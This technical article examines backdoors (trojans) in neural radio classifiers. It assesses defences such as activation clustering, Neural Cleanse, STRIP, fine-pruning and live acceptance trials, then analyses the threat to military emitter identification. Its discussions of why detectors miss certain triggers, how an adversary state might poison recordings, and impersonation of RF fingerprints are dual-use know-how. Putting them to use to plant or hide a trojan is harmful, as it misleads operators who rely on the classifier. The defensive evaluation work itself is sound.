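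An evaluator could still mistake one for the other, because both can show excellent validation accuracy followed by repeated, confident misclassification as one device. The usual test for a trigger can also mislead. Someone who compared Eve's random frames with her repeated frame would see the share labelled radio 4 rise from 38% to 98%, and might reasonably conclude that the repeated frame was a trigger.

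Testing each signal with and without the suspected trigger, in the same new setting, controls for errors that the setting alone causes. It would not show whether poisoning explains the repeated-frame result. To test that, the evaluator needs clean networks for comparison, with the same design as the suspect network and trained on recordings known to be clean from the same radios and receiver. If a clean network also gives Eve's repeated frame a single label, even one different from the suspect network's, poisoning is an unlikely explanation. If several clean networks do not, poisoning becomes more plausible. This second conclusion requires more than one clean network because two ordinary training runs can learn different features.

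An engineer can also mistake a trojan for domain shift. If a classifier labels radio 7 as radio 2 after being moved, the engineer will probably blame the move, and domain shift is the more common cause. A trojan could go unnoticed among such errors, especially if its target is a label the network already tends to predict in the new setting.

An attacker has reason to plant a trojan if he needs a particular label, or needs the error to appear only when he wants it. If he only has to pass as some authorised device, and the classifier can't reliably reject unknown devices, it may be enough to send a familiar frame from an unfamiliar radio.

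## Checking a classifier for a trojan and weakening its trigger

An evaluator who has to approve a radio classifier would normally start with records of where its data and weights came from, then examine the training signals and the trained network, and then set up screening for the signals that arrive in use. Live radio trials come last because they cost the most. The results of the early checks also determine which later ones are possible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the buyer of a finished model may have no right to see its training data, and that an old model's data may be lost. Without that data, an evaluator can still test the network with a few correctly labelled signals of their own. Li and colleagues needed only ten images per class for their detector, far too few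 to train a replacement classifier.

### The origin of the data and weights

An owner who has trusted recordings and enough computing power can remove a trojan without finding its trigger by retraining the network from scratch. Retraining also gives the owner a clean network for comparison, which several later checks need.

Otherwise the owner has to rely on checksums and collection logs. These can show that someone changed a file after its publication, but they can't rule out a trojan that was in the file from the start.

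Engineers often quantise a network before putting it on a small chip, rounding its weights to save memory. It makes sense to repeat every check below on the rounded weights, since those are the ones that will run in the field. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until the model is quantised. The attacker chooses weights whose rounding errors together produce the trojan, so tests on the original network find nothing. The paper concludes that no universal defence yet resists both these and ordinary backdoors. It covers image classifiers, but a radio classifier on an FPGA may go through the same rounding.

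### Inspecting the training signals

For modulation classifiers, a formula can test some of the labels. It scales a signal's symbols to an average power of 1, averages the fourth power of their amplitudes and subtracts 2. Without noise or echoes, the result is −1 for 8PSK, whose points all have amplitude 1, and −0.68 for QAM16. Rotating a signal doesn't change its amplitudes, so a rotated QAM16 signal relabelled as 8PSK still gives −0.68. A segment of 8 to 16 symbols gives only a rough value, and echoes distort it, so the check works better on a large group of suspect segments than on one. Huang and colleagues call this kind of check particularly effective against simple rotation, though they report no detection rate. The check misses their own hidden poison, which keeps the true label, and it can't test emitter labels.

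Activation clustering assumes that poisoned segments produce different outputs in the network's last hidden layer from genuine segments with the same target label. The evaluator trains the network on the suspect data, runs all the training segments that share a label through it, and saves these outputs, called activations. Software reduces each segment's activations to a few numbers, treats them as a point, and sorts the points into two groups with k-means. K-means places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

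Huang and colleagues tested this on their own attack at an SNR of 18 dB. The 8PSK segments formed one group, while the segments labelled BPSK formed two, which matched the 150 genuine and 100 poisoned examples. Longer trigger bursts made detection easier, and it was reliable for bursts above about 25 samples, the length usually needed for a reliable attack. The noise level had little effect, but Huang and colleagues assumed in their simulation that the channel left the trigger unchanged.

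Poisoning 40% of the target class makes clustering unusually easy. With 5%, the poisoned group might be too small for k-means to separate. And k-means with two centres always returns two groups, even when the data contain only one, so the evaluator needs a further measure of how distinct they are. The silhouette score is a common choice:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Here a is a point's average distance to the other points in its own group, and b is its average distance to the points in the other group. If a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 0.6. An average score near zero means the groups overlap. A high score does not prove poisoning, because unpoisoned recordings of one emitter could also form two groups if they were made on two days or with two receivers.

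In 2019, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu reported an accuracy above 98% for clustering, but the last step of their method was supervised classification rather than clustering. They used t-SNE to reduce the high-dimensional activations to two or three dimensions, then trained a support vector machine to separate clean points from poisoned ones. A support vector machine learns from labelled examples, so a defender would already need to know which points were poisoned, and could then simply delete them.

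The trained boundary would not help with the next suspect data set either. Standard t-SNE maps only the points it is given and has no rule for placing new ones, so a new data set produces a different map. The experiment had 80 poisoned segments, or 10% by the paper's own way of counting. If the points used to measure accuracy had the same mix, calling every one of them clean would have scored 90%, which is the baseline for judging the 98%. The result is good evidence that the trojan leaves a trace in the activations, but it does not give the detection rate for a defender who starts without labels.

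The same paper also tries an outlier test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. The anomaly index of a value Xᵢ is

$$\frac{|X_i-\operatorname{median}(X)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the index comparable with standard deviations when the values follow a normal distribution. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the value 10 has an index of 4.7. A value with an index above 2 counts as an outlier.

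Davaslioglu and Sagduyu applied the test to activations at 10 dB. With 480 poisoned segments the deviation was clearly larger, but with 48, about 6% of the set, they found no significant difference between clean and poisoned segments. The threshold of 2 would also produce false alarms, since about 4.6% of normally distributed values have an index above it. In a set of 752 clean and 48 poisoned segments, that means around 34 false alarms, even if the test flagged every poisoned segment.

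### Inspecting the trained network

Neural Cleanse works without the training data. For each label in turn, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give clean signals that label. It assumes that the attacker blends one fixed pattern into every signal:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,p),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_k |m_k|.$$

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each sample. Where it is 0 the signal stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern p replaces the signal. The constant λ penalises large masks. If the network has a trojan with 8PSK as its target, a small mask should be enough to produce the label 8PSK, while the other labels need larger ones. Neural Cleanse compares the mask sizes with the deviation test and raises an alarm if one label's mask is unusually small, with an index above 2. (The 2019 radio experiment borrowed the deviation test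 but not the search, so it was not a test of Neural Cleanse.)

The check can also flag a clean network. If mask sizes varied independently and normally across clean labels, the chance that at least one would be small enough to be flagged is about 22% with 11 labels and 42% with 24. Radio classifiers also respond to universal perturbations, which Li and colleagues describe as a kind of natural backdoor, and the search may find one of these in a clean network.

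The assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern fails for some radio triggers. A phase rotation turns x into $e^{j\theta}x$, so the change it makes, $(e^{j\theta}-1)x$, varies with the signal. Tang and colleagues' optimised triggers are fixed patterns, yet they found that these also stayed below the alarm level, for both modulations and emitters and with or without false labels. They do not explain why, but small patterns may have existed for the other labels too, so that the target label did not stand out.

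Li and colleagues propose a detector that does not assume a particular kind of trigger. It lets every signal x have its own small change, δₓ, but looks for changes that all shift the network's internal features, g, in the same direction, μ:

$$\min_{\delta,\,\mu}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[-\log p_t(x+\delta_x)+\lambda\,\big\lVert g(x+\delta_x)-g(x)-\mu\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

D is the small set of clean examples and pₜ is the probability of the label under test. With a trojan, the search should find a large common shift that varies little between examples. Without one, each example tends to need its own adversarial change, and the shifts point in different directions. The detector divides the spread of the shifts by the length of μ and looks for a label with an unusually low ratio. Li and colleagues tested it on image classifiers with four kinds of trigger, including one that warps the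 whole picture. A method that can find warping might also find rotation or amplifier distortion, but the published tests include no radio signals.

An evaluator may not need the attacker's exact trigger. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) had analysts build substitute triggers from a poisoned image classifier alone. They first made the classifier less sensitive to noise, then computed large adversarial changes and looked for suspicious patches of colour in the results. Triggers made from these patches worked as well as the originals or better, and the method did not break clean classifiers. It only applies to triggers that cover a patch of the picture, and it depends on a person recognising something odd, which would be much harder on an IQ plot. Someone other than the original attacker could also exploit a poisoned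 classifier this way.

### Repairing a suspect network

Fine-pruning runs clean signals through the network, removes the neurons that respond least, and then briefly trains the rest on clean data. It relies on the trojan using neurons that are idle on clean signals. In an emitter classifier, a neuron that responds only to one rarely recorded radio could look idle too, and removing it would make the classifier worse at identifying that radio. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* mentions two earlier radio studies that discuss fine-pruning but gives no results from them. Zhao and colleagues decided against testing it on their trojaned encoders because it can reduce accuracy, and people download pre-trained encoders for their accuracy.

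Fine-tuning continues the training on clean data without removing anything from the network. It works only if the network loses the trojan as it adapts. Clean accuracy rose, but triggered signals still got wrong labels at a high rate in most tests. That rate fell slightly only for one small encoder that works on raw samples, and only when fine-tuning updated 60% of the parameters. The loss function explains this result, since clean signals barely activate the response to the trigger and training on them therefore does little to change it.

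In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues also tried knowledge distillation. They retrained a copy of the suspect encoder on clean data, then trained the suspect encoder to imitate the copy. Afterwards, between 11% and 93% of triggered signals got a wrong label, depending on the encoder and the data. Error rates on triggered signals were still high in more than half of the combinations, and accuracy on clean signals fell in about a third. An owner who distils a suspect encoder therefore can't assume that the trojan is gone, and can't check directly without the trigger.

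In a radio-specific defence from 2026, Sagduyu and colleagues add randomly generated trigger waveforms to the received training signals and keep the correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore such waveforms. The defender does not need to know the attacker's waveform. The researchers report that the defence works in their simulation of image transmission, but nobody appears to have tried it on emitter identification. It would probably help most against weak added patterns like those it trains on, and less against a rotation or an amplifier distortion.

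### Screening incoming signals

A classifier's confidence is a poor way to detect a trojan, because a successful trojan produces the false label with high confidence. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* reaches a similar conclusion about errors that don't involve a trojan.

STRIP tests each signal by mixing it with several clean signals and classifying every mixture. An ordinary signal should produce varied labels, because the mixing obscures it. If a trigger controls the output, the target label should come back almost every time. STRIP measures the variety by entropy:

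$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where pᵢ is the probability of label i. The entropy is 0 when one label is certain, 1 when two are equally likely and 3.46 when 11 are. The defender measures the entropy of clean signals first and then rejects any signal whose entropy is unusually low.

The method assumes that the trigger still controls the label after mixing, which is doubtful for weak radio triggers. Tang's emitter trigger with changed labels has about 0.24% of the signal's energy, so a second signal of equal strength has over 400 times the energy of the trigger. If mixing masks the trigger, the entropy looks normal even though the trigger works on unmixed signals. Tang and colleagues found that entropies for their trojaned networks closely resembled those for clean ones, mostly between 0 and 0.4. Similarly, average entropy for Zhao's encoders shifted by between −0.02 and +0.05. Zhao and colleagues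 also tried an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that become separated early as outliers. Adding the trigger raised the share of outliers by about 0.06 on ORACLE and lowered it by about 0.05 on WiSig, so the test was not a usable way to detect the trigger.

Salmi and Bogucka ran Neural Cleanse, STRIP and activation clustering on three modulation trojans, and on their amplifier trojan in the other paper:

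| Trigger | Neural Cleanse index (alarm above 2) | STRIP entropy gap | STRIP confidence | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-location noise | 1.1 | 0.05 | 60% | 29.3% detected |
| Input-agnostic pattern | 2.6 | 0.8 | 95% | 72.2% detected |
| Pattern placed by an explanation method | 0.92–1.13 | 0.02 | 54% | 8.15% detected |
| Amplifier distortion | 0.92–1.13 | 0.02 (1.83 clean, 1.81 triggered) | Below 54% | Silhouette about 0.07 |

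All three methods reacted to the input-agnostic pattern, so they can catch some radio trojans. This pattern best fits the assumptions behind Neural Cleanse and STRIP because the attacker adds the same waveform to every signal. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for clustering, so the 72.2% figure is hard to judge.

The bottom two rows deserve less trust. Their Neural Cleanse ranges, entropy gaps and confidence figures are practically the same, although the two triggers are quite different and were tested on signals of different lengths. This could be a coincidence, but the two sets of figures may not come from separate tests. The Neural Cleanse range also does not fit the definition of the index. *Physical Backdoor Attack* reports the range for all 11 modulations, but the modulation with the median mask size must have an index of 0, so the range should include 0. The numbers would make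 sense if they were ratios of each mask's size to the median. In that case no label stood out, but the alarm level of 2 would not apply.

In the amplifier test, the attacker added a pattern picked at random for each signal from a large collection. That variety is a better explanation for Neural Cleanse's miss than the one the paper gives, which is that Neural Cleanse cannot reproduce clipping as an added pattern.

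The silhouette score of 0.07 is weak evidence against clustering too. Salmi and Bogucka expected a score above 0.4 for successful detection, but they computed theirs from clean and triggered test signals, whereas Huang and colleagues clustered the training segments that shared a label. A test set with 11 modulations can split into two groups in many ways, most of them unrelated to the trigger. The network computes its labels from these activations, or from a layer just after them, so if it gave clean and triggered QAM16 signals different labels, their activations must have differed. A fairer test would cluster the training segments that carry the target label.

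### Processing signals to weaken a trigger

A receiver can also change signals before they reach the classifier to try to disrupt any trigger. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried random rotation, which cut clean accuracy from 80% to 52%, or to 37% when they rotated the test signals too. They concluded that rotation is not a defence, but their text doesn't include an attack success rate for either case, so it is unclear whether rotation stopped the trojan.

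The drop in accuracy may also be overstated, because the original 80% probably depended partly on phase cues in the simulated data. The 37% is also odd because rotating the test signals makes them more like the rotated training signals, which should not have lowered accuracy. A network with more training data or longer training might have lost much less.

The effects of the other measures are predictions from the received-signal equation, and no published trojan test appears to have measured them. Offset correction estimates the carrier frequency offset and phase from a known part of the packet and rotates the samples back. If the attacker rotated the whole packet by a constant angle, this removes the rotation. But if the trigger is a pattern added at the transmitter, correction makes it more effective by returning it to the phase the attacker designed.

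Equalisation has the same drawback. It undoes much of the channel's distortion, so it repairs a pattern that came from the same transmitter along with the rest of the signal. A pattern from a separate transmitter arrives through a different channel, so the equaliser's correction is wrong for it. Amplifier distortion largely survives, because equalisation reverses echoes and filtering but does not restore amplitudes the amplifier has compressed.

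For emitter identification, these corrections can remove the fingerprint as well as the trigger. Perfect offset correction leaves every radio with zero offset, so a classifier can no longer use frequency offsets to tell radios apart. An equaliser also removes small differences between the transmitters' own filters, because it can't separate them from the channel's filtering. IQ imbalance and amplifier faults may remain, but the owner has to retrain on corrected signals and measure how much accuracy is left. WiSig's two versions, with and without equalisation, would be a good starting point.

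Resampling recomputes the signal at slightly different instants, which weakens a noise-like pattern but hardly affects a smooth one. Starting each segment at a random point would disturb triggers that occupy fixed positions. This would do little harm to a modulation classifier, but could do more to an emitter classifier that relies on the beginning of a packet.

A filter that keeps only the signal's frequency band may be more useful. A trigger made of abrupt changes to single samples spreads its energy over the whole recorded band. If the signal fills a quarter of that band, the filter removes about three-quarters of the trigger's energy. But it also removes any part of the emitter's fingerprint outside the signal's band, such as the faint spillover from an overdriven amplifier.

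Training on varied channels can make a trojan more reliable too, because any poisoned segments still in the training set go through the same variations. The owner should therefore clean the data before adding the variations.

### Live trials and the limits of an acceptance test

A live trial should use transmitters, places, days and at least one receiver that did not contribute to the training data. Suppose the classifier labels 300 signals from such a trial without an error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

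$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099,$$

so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the ordinary error rate is below about 1%.

The calculation assumes 300 independent trials. Three hundred segments from one recording share the same radio, channel and receiver, so they provide much less evidence. If the evaluator records 30 segments in each of ten sessions, and the classifier tends to get all the segments in a session right or all of them wrong, the effective number of trials is ten and the bound rises to 26%.

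Even a perfect bound on the ordinary error rate does not cover a trigger that was absent from the trials. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of 0.1% and a trojan that works every time has a 74% chance of passing 300 clean trials, the same as an untampered classifier with that error rate. More clean trials would tighten the bound on ordinary errors without making the trigger any more likely to appear, because the attacker chose a feature that ordinary signals lack.

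A small loss of clean accuracy is also an unreliable sign of a trojan. Some of Tang's trojans caused no loss, and an evaluator would need about 9,000 independent signals for each of two networks to distinguish 93.3% from 94.3% reliably, or somewhat fewer if both classify the same signals.

An evaluator can test particular triggers by sending each signal with and without the suspected feature and comparing the results with those from clean networks. If none of 300 independent triggered signals gets the target label, that trigger's success rate is below about 1% at that strength and under those conditions. How much this rules out depends on the kind of trigger. A constant rotation of QAM16 has only one setting, the angle, and testing eight angles from 10° to 80° covers its range in steps of 10°. Noise patterns can't be covered with a short list of tests, because two random patterns barely match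 each other and testing one gives almost no information about another.

It also helps to test the checks on a harmless trojan that the evaluator has planted. This means training a separate copy of the network with a known trigger, then putting it through the same inspection, screening and radio trial as the suspect classifier. If the checks miss the planted trojan, the suspect classifier's clean result is weak evidence that it has no trojan. Catching the planted trojan shows only that the checks work on that kind of trigger, in that network and over that radio link.

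## Judging the threat to military emitter identification

In the published attacks, IQ samples go directly into a single classifier. Military receivers usually process a signal in several steps before classifying it, and a trojan can act only in a step that uses a trained network. The threat therefore depends on how the signal is processed between the antenna and the operator.

### From pulse to identity

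Armed forces use two kinds of equipment to detect radars. A radar warning receiver alerts an aircraft's crew to radars that threaten them, while an electronic support system surveys the signals in an area and locates their sources more precisely. Both begin by detecting pulses. According to RF Cafe's *Signal Sorting Methods and Direction Finding*, reprinted from an electronic-warfare handbook, a receiver can measure a single pulse's frequency, width, strength, time of arrival and direction of arrival. The receiver stores these measurements in a short record called a pulse descriptor word.

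Pulses from different radars arrive mixed together, so the next step, deinterleaving, sorts them into one group per radar. Suppose pulses arrive at 0, 0.2, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.0 milliseconds. Those at 0, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 fit a radar that transmits every millisecond, and the other three fit one that transmits every 1.3 milliseconds. Scholl and Brüggenwirth (2023), in *Incremental Deinterleaving of Radar Emitters*, call successful deinterleaving a prerequisite for accurate classification. Features that no single pulse has, such as the interval between pulses and the antenna's scan pattern, can also be measured from the groups.

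The system then compares each group with a library of known radars, which analysts build from earlier encounters. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, describe this as essentially a memory game. A clear match normally identifies the type of radar, and the system records partial or missing matches for further analysis. To tell which individual radar of that type is transmitting, the system needs emitter identification, which Scholl and Brüggenwirth include in the classification step.

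The operator sees the emitter's identity on a display, with a direction or position and a threat assessment. Warning receivers sometimes start countermeasures directly, so a false identity could do harm fastest there. Electronic support systems seldom start countermeasures, but they frequently record signals for later use, which few warning receivers do. A hostile signal is therefore most likely to enter a training set through an electronic support system.

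Communications signals often last much longer than radar pulses, and different measurements are useful, such as bandwidth, modulation and transmission timing. A modulation classifier can supply one of these. Two radios built to the same standard match on nearly all of them, so telling the radios apart depends mainly on fingerprints and direction.

### Where deep learning is being tried

Public sources contain a lot of research but very little information about equipment in service. In their 2021 work, Vedula and colleagues treat library matching as the existing method and machine learning as a goal. They call this goal cognitive electronic warfare, meaning algorithms that let an aircraft learn about new threats and counter them in flight.

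DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme in 2017. It also supplied a WiFi data set that still appears in the literature. *Survey of Cross-scenario Specific Emitter Identification Technology* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a method that reached 80% accuracy on this data set across different receivers, places and times. The best result it lists for the ORACLE data set is 99%. ORACLE's favourable recording conditions may explain as much of the gap as the methods do.

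Current papers address problems that a military user would recognise. *A Specific Emitter Identification Algorithm for Variable Modulation Radar Emitters* (Pang, Wang and Zheng, 2025) addresses how to recognise individual radars after they change their modulation. *Unsupervised Specific Emitter Identification Based on Directed Graph Connectivity*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese army's engineering university, deals with uncooperative emitters, for which labelled recordings are scarce and the number of emitters is unknown. This work makes it plausible that deep networks will identify military emitters, if they don't already, but it does not show that any force has fielded such a network.

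### What carries over from WiFi and LoRa

The largest difference from the published experiments is the pulse descriptor word, which summarizes a radar pulse with measurements such as its strength, frequency and arrival time. Tang's trigger for emitter classifiers had 0.24% of the signal's energy. Added to a radar pulse, it would raise the measured strength by about 0.01 dB and hardly affect the frequency or arrival time. A network given only descriptor words would therefore receive almost no trace of the trigger. Most published triggers matter only if the classifier receives the IQ samples, which it probably needs for identifying individual emitters but not for matching radar types.

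A trojan in a network that takes descriptor words as input would need a trigger in the measurements, such as the spacing of the pulses. The channel would distort this kind of trigger much less. If the distance between radar and receiver shrinks at 300 metres a second, an interval of one millisecond changes by only a nanosecond, and phase errors have no effect. But deinterleaving software and analysts look for unusual spacing, and they might record it as another mode of the same radar. No published trojan experiment appears to have tested such a trigger.

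Radar differs from WiFi even when the network reads IQ samples. A one-microsecond pulse sampled 100 million times a second gives 100 samples, too few to fill the 1,024-sample segments used in some modulation experiments. Many radar pulses also have a constant amplitude, so an amplitude trigger that relies on the high peaks of OFDM would not work on them. Repetition helps the attacker, however, because a radar can send the same altered pulse thousands of times.

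The longest distance between transmitter and receiver in the ORACLE set is 62 feet, or 19 metres. At 19 kilometres the same transmission would arrive 60 dB weaker. A powerful radar can make up for that loss while its beam points at the receiver, but a receiver outside the main beam gets a much weaker signal. A small radio lacks the power to make up for it, and a trigger that needs 15 dB of SNR, as Tang's shorter one did in the earlier calculation, might rarely get it.

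Movement adds a Doppler shift. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second towards a 10 GHz radar receives its signal about 8,300 Hz above the transmitted frequency. A one-microsecond pulse is so short that this shift turns the phase by only 3°, which would hardly harm a trigger within that pulse. Over one of ORACLE's WiFi segments, which last about 26 microseconds, the same shift would turn the phase by about 77°.

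Dense signals are harder to account for. According to RF Cafe, a receiver that covers a wide band in all directions may have to handle a million pulses a second, and a narrow-band one 100,000. If all pulses last one microsecond and arrive at random, about 86% of them overlap another pulse at the higher rate and 18% at the lower. Filters can separate many of the overlapping pulses by frequency. In the published trojan tests, the classifier receives signals from only one transmitter at a time.

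Aircraft transponders come closer to military conditions than office WiFi does because they are real transmitters on moving aircraft. In *Transformer-based identification for ADS-B transmitters*, Zheng, Zhang and Tan tested a network on ADS-B signals, which aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The network identified 95.86% of signals correctly when the test data came from the same period as the training data, and 84.33% when they came from another period. In the second test, it mislabeled about one signal in six with no attacker present. An operator who knows this will not act on one label alone, but may also fail to notice errors caused by a trojan.

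Researchers have little chance of doing better with public data. The survey by Yan and colleagues lists 15 open data sets for emitter identification under changed conditions. Most contain WiFi, LoRa or drone signals. Only three include radar, one with ships' navigation radars and one with civil aviation signals. Some of the accuracies in the survey come from image collections such as Office-31, so they don't measure performance on radio signals.

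Most trojan experiments use a closed set, in which the network must choose one of the transmitters it trained on. A military system should also be able to label a signal "unknown", so a trigger would have to make the signal pass the rejection test as well as change its label. Yang's method uses no labels. It divides the fingerprints into small dense groups, links neighbouring groups and merges those that are connected, so it doesn't need the number of emitters in advance. A trigger could still distort the groups, but there is no target label to tie it to during grouping.

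### The missing radar experiment

No published study appears to have planted a trojan in a classifier of radar emitters or of any military emitter. Despite its similar subject, *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews attacks, including backdoors, on networks that recognise objects in radar images rather than networks that identify the radar itself. Neither the Iridium satellite experiment nor the live trial with hand movements closely resembles an attack on a military emitter classifier. The first added its trigger in software, and the second used the attacker's own body as the target of a cooperative radar.

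*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of sound classifiers, extends its argument to electronic warfare but includes no radio test. It notes that the emitters of most interest are often rare in the training data. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 recordings come from one rare radar, and an insider relabels 16 of them as background. The network will probably learn to classify that radar as background with or without a trigger, and overall accuracy can fall by at most 0.2 percentage points if the test data have the same mix. An attacker with access to the labels might prefer this cruder method for a rare emitter, and an evaluator can look for it by checking accuracy separately for each class.

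### What an outside attacker controls

A foreign state controls the waveform of the transmissions its opponent wants to record, an advantage that an attacker on a commercial network usually lacks. It also owns several kinds of emitter, so if the target class is another of its own radars, it could supply the genuine recordings of that class that a clean-label attack needs. The opponent's analysts would then help the attack by labelling those recordings correctly.

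It is much less certain that the network would learn the trigger from correctly labelled signals. In the radio experiments that achieved this, the attacker used a trained network or controlled the loss function. The attacker in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* alters signals before transmission, but also changes their labels. So nobody has demonstrated the version of the attack that a foreign state could attempt with transmitters alone.

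The attacker also doesn't know how the opponent's receiver filters the signal, where it cuts segments, which corrections it makes or what network it uses. A wrong guess about any of these could make the trigger useless. He cannot be sure that the opponent recorded the altered signals, chose them for training or kept them after inspection. He would get no direct sign that the trigger worked, because a passive receiver sends nothing back. A change in jamming or in an aircraft's course might be a clue, but the crew could have reacted to another sensor.

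Slow signal collection and library updates make this worse. Specialists interviewed by Vedula and colleagues said that collecting a needed signal takes days to months on average, and writing a library update takes about six months. An emergency update can take less than a week if the intelligence already exists. These figures are for conventional libraries, but a new network would also need recordings, labels and tests. The attacker might therefore have to transmit the trigger long before using it, and each repetition would give analysts another chance to notice it.

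Cognitive electronic warfare could make Trojan attacks easier. Vedula and colleagues argue that systems need to adapt within seconds to minutes. If an aircraft trained its classifier on signals received in flight, with labels assigned by software, hostile transmissions could influence the network before any analyst saw them. The attacker might also see how the aircraft responded to one signal in time to alter the next. The proposal by Vedula and colleagues doesn't require such unrestricted learning. An air force could allow quick library updates while keeping the network's weights fixed until someone had checked the new data.

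Someone inside the supply chain faces fewer obstacles than an outsider. Tang and colleagues report success rates above 99%, assuming the attacker controls outsourced training, as a contractor might. For a military buyer, the more urgent concern is where recordings and models come from, at least while networks do not learn in flight.

### Twenty-five segments and one channel

A receiver need not decide from one segment. It can label 25 segments of the same transmission and go with the majority. If a trigger makes each label wrong with probability p, and the segments are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

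$$P=\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}p^k(1-p)^{25-k}.$$

This is about 85% at p = 0.6 and about 15% at p = 0.4. Voting makes a trigger more effective if it works more than half the time and less effective if it works less often than that.

But segments that share a channel aren't independent. With ORACLE's settings, 25 consecutive segments last 0.64 milliseconds, during which an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second moves 16 centimetres. At a wavelength of one metre, the echoes will combine in nearly the same way throughout, so an echo that spoils the trigger in the first segment will probably spoil it in the other 24. Radar pulses are further apart in time, so their echoes may change more, though the transmitter and receiver hardware stay the same.

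For a rough idea of the effect, suppose the channel raises p by 0.3 in half of all contacts and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, so the average stays the same. Suppose also that the segments within one contact are independent.

| Average p | Majority wrong, independent segments | Majority wrong, channel good or bad for the whole contact | Majority wrong, all segments alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 85% | 51% | 60% |
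| 0.4 | 15% | 49% | 40% |

When the segments of a contact share a channel, the better trigger is less likely to win a vote across them than if they were independent, and the worse one is more likely to. The attack on simulated OFDM signals that succeeded about 80% of the time would win a vote of 25 independent segments almost every time. But if its failures came from fading, it might fail completely in one contact out of five. Published averages over thousands of segments cannot distinguish these cases, so testers should report how many separate contacts ended with the false identity.

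The majority calculation also treats all wrong labels as the same. If 40% of segments get the true label and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, each wrong label gets only 6%, and the true label will nearly always have the most votes. A trojan that consistently produces one wrong label is therefore much more likely to change the result than an attack that spreads its errors over many labels.

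### Cross-checks by location, other sensors and analysts

A trojan changes the network's label but does not change the other measurements of the signal. If it makes the network label a fire-control radar as a navigation radar, the frequency and pulse interval will still match the library entry for the fire-control radar, so an ordinary library check on the same pulses should expose the conflict. This check is much weaker if the trojan swaps the labels of two individual radars of the same type, because both fit the same library entry.

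Signal strength can help expose the first kind of swap. A system can estimate an emitter's distance from the received strength and the transmitted power that the library lists for the assigned label. If the false label belongs to a radar with a hundredth of the power, the estimated distance will be a tenth of the true one, so a radar 100 kilometres away will seem to be 10 kilometres away. A ship's or aircraft's own radar may detect nothing at that distance.

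Direction is more useful for checking individual emitters. RF Cafe calls angle of arrival the best initial parameter for sorting, because an emitter cannot vary it from pulse to pulse. The label is doubtful if the classifier reports a known ship's radar but the bearings cross over land or somewhere the ship could not have reached since the last contact. A bearing error of 1° corresponds to about 1.7 kilometres at a range of 100 kilometres, so direction will not separate two ships sailing close together. It also does not help with an emitter that nobody has located before.

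A second sensor adds much less evidence if it uses the same classifier as the first. Two aircraft with copies of one trojaned classifier could report the same false identity, and an operator might take their agreement as confirmation. A camera, or a classifier trained separately on other recordings, gives better evidence.

Human analysts can use all of this, but Vedula's interviewees estimated that analyzing one signal takes one to four days on average. That may be soon enough to correct a library or a ship's recorded movements, but a pilot whose warning receiver has just misclassified a missile radar as harmless has to rely on automatic checks.

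### Other ways to obtain a false identity

An attacker would weigh a trojan against methods that don't tamper with the opponent's training. Of these, changing the waveform requires the least knowledge. Vedula and colleagues note that software-defined radars can produce new waveforms and switch rapidly between them, so a library of known signals fails to identify them. This works best if the opponent has never recorded the new waveform, whereas a trojan planted by radio requires the opponent to record the trigger beforehand.

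A radar that uses a new waveform is usually classed as an unknown emitter, which may itself put the crew on guard. The new waveform may also fail to hide which individual radar is transmitting. Pang and colleagues report that identification drops significantly when the modulation changes, but their adapted network still averaged over 94% at 10 dB. Radars are also limited in how they can vary their signals. According to the handbook, those that measure Doppler shift must hold their frequency for at least two pulses in a row.

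Impersonation can make an attacker's transmitter pass as a chosen device. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker whose accomplice has a receiver and the same classifier as the victim. The accomplice listens to both the attacker and the target device and reports how their fingerprints differ. A neural network then alters the attacker's signal until the classifier accepts it as the target's. With ten legitimate devices, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in most simulated conditions.

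The victim's classifier looks at the logarithm of the signal's power at each frequency, ω, and subtracts the average. Apart from noise, the received power is

$$\log P_r(\omega)=\log P_x(\omega)+2\log|H(\omega)|,$$

where P_x is the transmitted power spectrum and H describes the channel. Subtracting the average removes the channel term if the channel weakens all frequencies equally. Echoes weaken some frequencies more than others, and that difference remains. This probably explains the attack's worst results. Without a direct path, it still succeeded 97.4% of the time in one simulated office channel, but only 0.2% in another and 12.4% in a vehicle channel. Xu and colleagues give only the attack's success at these settings, so the classifier may have been failing on genuine signals as well.

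The simulated transmitters differed only in IQ imbalance, and the receivers had no hardware imperfections. A military attacker would also have trouble finding an accomplice with a copy of the opponent's classifier. But if he wants one of his own radars to pass for another of his radars, he can take his time measuring both, and he doesn't need access to anyone's training data if his imitation of the second radar's signal is good enough.

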